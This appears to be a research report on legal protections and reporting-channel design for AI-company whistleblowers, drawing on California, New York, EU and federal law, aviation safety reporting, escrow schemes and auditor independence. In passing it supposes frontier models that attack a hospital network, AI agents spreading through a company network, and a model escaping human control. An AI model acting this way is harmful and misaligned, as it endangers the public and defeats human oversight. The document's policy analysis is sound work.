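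In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, says they can do so anonymously through an online portal. James's office can follow up some of these reports because it has legal powers to investigate hacking, fraud and poor data security.

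### Europe protects reports of breaches

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than the American laws. It includes contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, and it also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not protect family members, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

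The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. A dangerous test result is not itself a breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. A company that released the hospital-hacking model in Europe with flimsy safeguards might violate that duty, even if it had broken no law in California. The directive also protects people who report a breach that is very likely to happen, and it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. So the engineer would have a plausible case before the release, depending on how a court interpreted the duty to reduce risk.

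In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online tool that insiders can use to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they prefer. Reports go to officials who can demand documents from the developer. Someone employed in San Francisco could also send a report, but protection against dismissal comes from the national laws of EU countries, and a Californian employer would probably have little to fear from them.

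European law can also protect an insider who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act within the time allowed, usually three months, or when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law expressly protects disclosure to the press. The American laws therefore protect insiders who give evidence to officials, while most people who warn the public take a risk and have good reason not to take company documents with them. This may be partly why public warnings about AI are so often vague.

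### The federal bills

No federal law specifically protects AI workers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees have long been protected when they report substantial and specific dangers, while private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties, would extend something close to this standard to AI companies. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a company's AI technology. Bullock and Arnold point out that employees could not sign these rights away, so a contract like OpenAI's old exit agreements could not stop them from going to the government.

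The bill covers "any failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, rather than the danger itself. AIWI and CARMA (2026), two groups that study AI whistleblowing and risk, want Congress to delete these words because they add an undefined requirement. If the engineer saw the test on Monday and called a regulator on Tuesday, the company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. Waiting would strengthen the engineer's legal position but leave less time before the release.

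Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment gave these protections their best chance of reaching a vote. The original bill had evidently not become law by mid-October, since the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was campaigning then for Congress to pass it.

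The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reports that it included whistleblower protections, compulsory outside audits and a provision overriding certain state AI laws. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House. The two sponsors later introduced part of it as a bill, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as covering audits and transparency reports. If Congress overrode SB 53 without equivalent protections to replace it, Californian insiders would be less protected than they are now.

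### Fifty casualties or a specific danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is vague, but courts have applied it before. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that her force had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers did not have to prove that a specific number of people would die at a specific place and time. She eventually got her job back.

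California's threshold depends mainly on the size of the potential harm. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of contributing to an accident that kills 20 people, and another has a 1% chance of contributing to one that kills 10,000. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who reports only the first danger, however likely the deaths are. It could protect one who reports the second if a court considers 1% a material risk. Under the federal standard, the first danger seems to qualify easily, while protection for reporting the second would depend on how the court weighed a small probability against an enormous harm.

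Bullock and Arnold argue for the federal bill with a hypothetical case that shows how high California's threshold is. Evaluators find that a model could carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The financial damage would be far below $1 billion, so the employee would need to argue that the damage to infrastructure could injure or kill enough people to meet the threshold.

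A high threshold directs officials' attention to the worst dangers and keeps disputes over minor faults out of court. But SB 53 is still vague, because it also requires the danger to be "specific and substantial". The high threshold also gives insiders a reason to exaggerate. An engineer who thinks an attack might kill ten patients is safer claiming that it might kill sixty. Officials who understand this should discount such numbers, even from employees who have not inflated them.

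Neither standard offers much protection for forecasts. A prediction that some later model will escape human control within a few years is hard to call specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect the federal bill to leave highly speculative fears unprotected. New York judges also routinely dismissed claims that didn't show a specific danger to public health before the state amended Section 740, according to a court decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. Many of those claims were probably about ordinary illegality, such as tax evasion, so the dismissals are weak evidence of how a judge would treat a log of a model attacking a hospital.

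### What companies promise their staff

Companies can offer more than the law requires. In July 2024 a group of OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's contracts had required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures, and it published that policy in October. The policy forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. OpenAI's 2025 framework for severe risks lets any employee use the policy to report a breach of the framework.

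Anthropic made similar commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. It promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and said it would not use non-disparagement terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. The second promise goes beyond American law. But the reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, and in the invented case the company followed its policy and the engineer's complaint is that the policy allows a dangerous release.

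The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models deals with this situation better. Its signs of a healthy company include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about a serious risk, whether or not the company has broken a rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

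SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports from covered employees and gives them monthly updates. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least every three months. Directors would therefore learn of a concern that managers had rejected, which they might not if an employee e-mailed an executive instead. LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reported an honest hunch could therefore be punished if the company identified them.

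The public evidence on whether staff trust these channels comes mostly from people who have fallen out with their employers. In September 2024 four former insiders from Google, Meta and OpenAI testified to the Senate about the pressures on whistleblowers. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed, said that "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". Their accounts show that some well-informed people were afraid, but not how common the fear was. The hearing also took place before OpenAI published its policy.

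All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, although the company said it already had an anonymous hotline. They may have distrusted the hotline or wanted to reach people outside OpenAI. AI companies could find out what the rest of their staff think by letting an outside body run an anonymous survey. It should ask whether employees know where to report a danger, whether they would do so, and whether they know anyone who has regretted reporting one.

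### Trade secrets and too many reports

Companies' main objection is that broad protection would let employees give away valuable secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed this point. Gandhi partly agreed, arguing that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly would go "really high". Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, also told legislators that the wording about danger was inherently subjective and that researchers in a new field can disagree a good deal about what is risky.

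The fear that whistleblowing could expose secrets is reasonable, since a rival could learn from a test log how the company trains its models, or a criminal could learn how to attack a hospital. The usual reply is that these laws protect only disclosures to people who have a reason to see such material. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill covers reports to officials or within the company, so it would not protect an employee who sent the log to a competitor or a newspaper. California also exempts whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on.

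These limits reduce the risk of leaks but don't remove it, since governments also get hacked. Federal trade-secret law already gives people immunity for confidentially disclosing secrets to officials, but only when they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer whose test reveals a dangerous capability but no suspected violation can't rely on that immunity.

The business groups also argued that existing law was sufficient, partly on the grounds that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety. They appear to be wrong about the act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes it as protecting employees of listed companies who disclose fraud or breaches of securities rules. The act could help an engineer whose company had hidden the hospital test from investors, but not one whose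 company had simply accepted the risk.

Nobody yet has good evidence on whether officials would receive more reports than they could handle. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual, anonymised information about reports from employees covered by SB 53. A small number of reports would not prove that officials could handle the volume under broader protection, because SB 53 leaves out contractors and many employees, and others may be too frightened to report. New York's figures might be more useful, since its law already covers contractors and has no casualty threshold. The New York law also discourages baseless lawsuits by allowing a court to make an employee pay the employer's legal costs, although that could also worry honest employees.

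## Designing reporting channels that produce believable warnings

A reporting channel can get an insider's warning checked by someone else. An authentic test log is much stronger evidence than an employee's word, so a channel is most useful when it leads someone to check the warning against the log. Whether that happens depends on who receives the report, who learns the reporter's name, whether the channel compares reports with one another, whether anyone has to respond, and how early the channel records the concern.

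### Skill and power to inspect

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

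Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA about anything that seemed unsafe. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with backgrounds as pilots, controllers or mechanics read each report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter for details, and they combine separate reports of the same event into one record. If a report describes a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the official standards, but that it would enlarge the painted "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway.

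By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. A channel for AI insiders can likewise accept thousands of minor or mistaken concerns without overwhelming officials, if people who understand the subject read them quickly and pass on only a few. But it has to pay those people, and AI companies would be competing to hire them.

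Experts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) review pilots' reports, but NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify the reports. An alert about an airport's pavement is therefore only a pilot's account that an expert has found plausible until the airport sends someone to look.

The organisation with the power to act on warnings may not examine them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes there, but did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. It also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the safety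 board, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. This may not have been NASA's system, since airlines run voluntary reporting systems too.

An AI reporting channel could separate the body that receives reports from the regulator that can inspect and punish. The FAA tried collecting reports itself in May 1975, with little success. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that the regulator's enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the system, so the FAA asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". In an AI channel, a trusted body could likewise receive the report and question the reporter, then pass a version without the name to a regulator with the power to demand the log.

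### Hidden from the employer but not from the recipient

NASA's analysts know who sent a report while they are working on it, so they can ask the reporter questions. This avoids the doubts that arise when an anonymous employee sends an incomplete account and then stops responding. When the analysts finish, they remove the name, send the reporter a date-stamped slip as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

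Destroying the originals means investigators can't go back to the pilot who first noticed a hazard if it later causes a crash.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report to NASA. If they unintentionally break a rule and report it within 10 days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences, provided the event was not a crime or an accident and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The waiver encourages people to admit their own mistakes, which they have little reason to invent. An AI regulator could offer a similar deal to an engineer who switched off a monitoring system by mistake.

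Removing a name from a report hides a pilot among many thousands of others, but it protects an engineer much less if only eight people saw a test. The recipient would have to describe the danger in words that any of the eight might have used. A regulator could also request a large batch of test records that includes the important one, just as random inspections make a tip harder to trace.

### Noise that gives everyone an excuse

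An experiment in Bangladesh shows how to protect people even when someone sees their individual answers. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), the economists Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath describe phone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer. For some workers, the survey system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, and the workers knew this. A manager who saw a complaint next to a worker's name could not tell whether it came from the worker or the system.

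Workers in this group reported far more mistreatment than those who answered direct questions, even after the researchers corrected for the complaints they had added. Reports of physical harassment rose by about 290%, from 1.5% of workers to nearly 6%. Reports of sexual harassment rose by about 270%, from 1.8%, and reports of threats by about 45%, from 9.9%. The researchers couldn't check each report, and adding complaints also makes it safer to lie. But workers gain little from a false complaint that can't be traced to them, so it is more likely that workers who were asked directly had been afraid to report real mistreatment.

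Suppose an AI company asks 200 employees whether they have seen a manager skip a required safety test, and the system randomly changes one in five "no" answers to "yes". If 10 people have seen it and say so, the survey should record about 48 yeses, of which 38 are false. If a manager finds a "yes" next to someone's name, there is only about a one in five chance that the person gave that answer. An analyst who knows the rate of false answers can use the 48 yeses to estimate that 10 are real. But random variation could easily move that estimate by 7 in either direction, so the company could barely distinguish 10 witnesses from none.

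The method is better at finding problems that are common in a large workforce than at finding a single alarming test that a few people saw. It also produces no evidence that anyone can inspect. Directors could use it to decide whether to investigate further, and in which department.

### Sealed reports that wait for a match

In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a way for witnesses to avoid being the first to complain. In one of their main examples, a victim of sexual harassment files a sealed complaint with a neutral party, which forwards it to the authorities only if someone else complains about the same person. Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, has built a similar "digital safe" where workers can store encrypted information. Psst can then connect people who have related concerns. People who use such a safe have good reason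 to keep quiet about it, so for now the arithmetic is better evidence for matching witnesses than the public record is.

Suppose eight people saw a test in which a model broke into a copy of a hospital's network. If each would speak up alone with a probability of 5%, the chance that anybody does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Now suppose that each would file a sealed report with a probability of 30%, because it stays sealed unless a colleague files one too. To find the chance of at least two reports, subtract the chance that nobody files and the chance that exactly one person does:

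1 − 0.7⁸ − (8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷) = 1 − 0.058 − 0.198 ≈ 74%

The escrow more than doubles the chance that a warning gets out, but only because people are much more willing to file a sealed report. If sealing raised their willingness from 5% to just 10%, the chance of a match would be 19%, which is worse than having no escrow. Willingness has to roughly triple before the escrow helps. The escrow also doesn't help very small groups. With two witnesses, there is a 9% chance that both file, compared with about a 10% chance that at least one would have spoken up without the escrow.

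False reports can also match. Suppose that if the danger were not real, each of the eight would still have a 10% chance of misreading the test and filing a report. A listener initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real, then learns only that the escrow opened. The table shows how the listener's updated belief depends on the number of reports needed to open the escrow.

| Reports needed | Chance it opens if the danger is real | Chance it opens if not | Listener's belief once it opens |
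|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 74% | 19% | 31% |
| 3 | 45% | 4% | 57% |

Reports from two independent employees, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would normally raise belief to 50%. Here, two matching reports raise it only to 31%, because with eight possible filers, two mistaken reports turn up fairly often. The recipient should therefore ask how many people saw the test. The estimate in the third row may still be too high, since all eight saw the same test.

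Requiring three matching reports before a warning is released makes it more believable, but more than half of true warnings are then never released. A threshold of two is probably better if the recipient can inspect the log, because the matching reports then only have to justify asking for it.

The main drawback of escrow is the wait for a second report. If an engineer files a sealed report a month before a dangerous model's release and no colleague files one, nobody is warned. The escrow could let the engineer choose a date on which the report opens anyway. It also has to verify filers' identities, or a manager could file a fake report to open a real one. For the same reason, it should send matched reports to a lawyer or an official, not to the company.

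An escrow that held test logs from several AI companies would be very attractive to thieves. It could usually find a match with only the date of the test and a sentence about what went wrong, and an official could demand the log later.

### A right to a reasoned answer

NASA's aviation safety reporting system issued 130 alerts in its first quarter, in 1976. Billings, one of the system's founders, wrote that the FAA and others had responded to 108 of them and were acting on 70. Replies later became much rarer. According to an older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the response rate was between 24% and 36% in each year from 1999 to 2006. Manufacturers lowered the average, but even among other recipients the rate fell as low as 32% in some years. A pilot who hears nothing can't tell whether somebody fixed the hazard, rejected the report or never read it.

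Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with the agency on a safety question can file a "differing professional opinion" and have a right to an answer. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the opinion and writes a report. One member is chosen from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then makes a decision and explains it, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

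Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014 and again on appeal. The rejections don't prove he was wrong, and outsiders could eventually read both sides and judge whether the agency had addressed his points.

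The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring got an answer about the release schedule. If the executives had been required to tell them in writing whether anyone was monitoring the tests properly, somebody would have had to find out. Making someone check may be the greatest benefit of requiring an answer, and it works even if the executives don't believe the employees.

The nuclear procedure is slow. Peck's case took about a year, and an AI company can release several models in that time. A company would need to set a much shorter deadline, and ideally hold the release until it had replied to the complaint. The agency also judges complaints about itself, and managers usually know who complained. Some of the commission's staff have said they fear that using the procedure would hurt their careers.

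*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a way around this last problem. It considers a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of human-level AI, and recommends a channel for technical staff that resolves disagreements instead of only recording them. A surrogate would represent the dissenter to preserve anonymity. The surrogate might struggle with technical questions, but could get answers from the dissenter.

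For warnings that can't wait for a panel, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI company could use a similar system when AI agents are already moving through its network. Speed alone would not have been enough at OpenAI in June 2026, because the on-call staff received the alert and decided to let the test continue.

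### Records from before the outcome

On 31 July 1985, six months before the Challenger disaster, Roger Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering that seal failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The memo's date shows that he was not writing in hindsight. As far as the public knows, the former OpenAI employees who were not surprised by the planted recording device had no such record to show reporters.

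Dates also help show whether reports are independent. If three engineers each wrote down the same concern before any of them had discussed it, their reports deserve more weight than three written after a news story. NASA's 10-day limit similarly gets pilots to write down what happened before they forget it or hear other people's versions.

A useful record would include what the insider saw, what they expect to happen, by when, and how likely they think it is. If a company or an outside body kept all the records, including those of warnings that came to nothing, it could eventually estimate how often people in each job raise false alarms. The estimate would still be rough because, as NASA cautions, voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events.

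Companies have a reason to dislike records of employees' concerns, because a written concern that managers ignored can hurt the company in court. Managers may prefer to discuss concerns in person, and some employees may record trivial worries to protect themselves from blame. Records on a company's own systems can also disappear or reveal who wrote them.

An employee can use cryptography to prove later that a document existed on a certain date and hasn't been altered since. The employee runs the document through a standard program that produces a short code, called a hash, and gives the code to an outside lawyer, who notes the date. Changing a single letter of the document would change the code. The lawyer learns nothing about the document's contents. The hash doesn't prove that the document was true, and an employee who kept a copy might have broken company rules.

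### Who could check an AI warning

NASA can publish most of what pilots tell it, but a criminal might learn from an AI test log how to attack a hospital or make a weapon. The person who reads the log therefore needs security clearance as well as technical skill. Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are well suited to reading these logs, since their staff already handle dangerous test results. The advantage of the EU's reporting tool is that it reaches officials who can demand documents.

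An insider who is unsure whether a result is alarming may want advice before reporting it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets AI employees ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This should prevent some false alarms, although an expert who hears only a vague description can't give a very confident answer.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could check a report fastest. If an engineer told such an evaluator about the hospital test on Monday, the evaluator might be able to rerun it by Friday. This would work only if the access agreement let employees raise any safety concern with the evaluator and let the evaluator pursue it without the company's permission. The agreement for the METR and Redwood examination limited the investigators to certain questions. Tomek Korbak's dismissal shows why a company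 should put in writing what its staff may tell evaluators.

California passed two laws in September 2026 that could increase the supply of qualified evaluators. The first requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The second sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing the controls that companies need to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would create its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

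AB 1405 would make audits easier to judge. Auditors must describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access, and they must keep their supporting documents for 10 years. METR volunteered much the same information about its work at OpenAI, but a less scrupulous auditor might not. However, auditors have to give the report only to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. Since these audits cover compliance with state law, they are also better suited to checking claims about a company's processes than a discovery that a model has a dangerous ability.

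Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives a company's employees a way to take a concern to an evaluator, and SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 protects an audit firm's staff if they report that the firm has broken the law's rules, but not if they report that a client's model is dangerous, so the gap that SB 53 created for contractors remains.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider making the board a contact point for employees with concerns. The board could take a concern to the directors responsible for risk and advise the employee on getting legal help. Because the board would belong to the company or work under contract to it, an employee could discuss secrets more freely than with an outsider. According to the paper, employees must know about this role and trust the board, and at least one member needs relevant experience.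 Schuett and colleagues call the idea promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse", for instance if the board accidentally revealed an employee's name to management.

Such boards can also have very little power. The paper cites Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, where nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. A board that management can bypass on a major product is unlikely to get hold of a test log that management wants to keep private.

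### Who pays the person who checks

A company can capture a reporting channel without breaking any rules, by choosing who runs it, paying for it and deciding whether to renew the contract. NASA makes a similar point about airlines' own reporting programmes, where a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad.

California's laws partly address this problem. Under the SB 813 criteria, a developer may pay an evaluator the market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. AB 1405 forbids auditors from assessing their own work. Audit firms also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids them from seeking or accepting a job there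 while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon after finishing a lenient report.

Even under the fee rule, which keeps an evaluator's pay independent of today's result, the evaluator can expect to lose next year's contract for being strict. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists reported a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

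AI evaluations would be harder to police in this way, because two competent teams can test the same model and get different results, while a chimney's emissions are either above the limit or not. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a state that assigned evaluators at random would have little choice. But the state could still pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat a few tests without telling the first team which ones.
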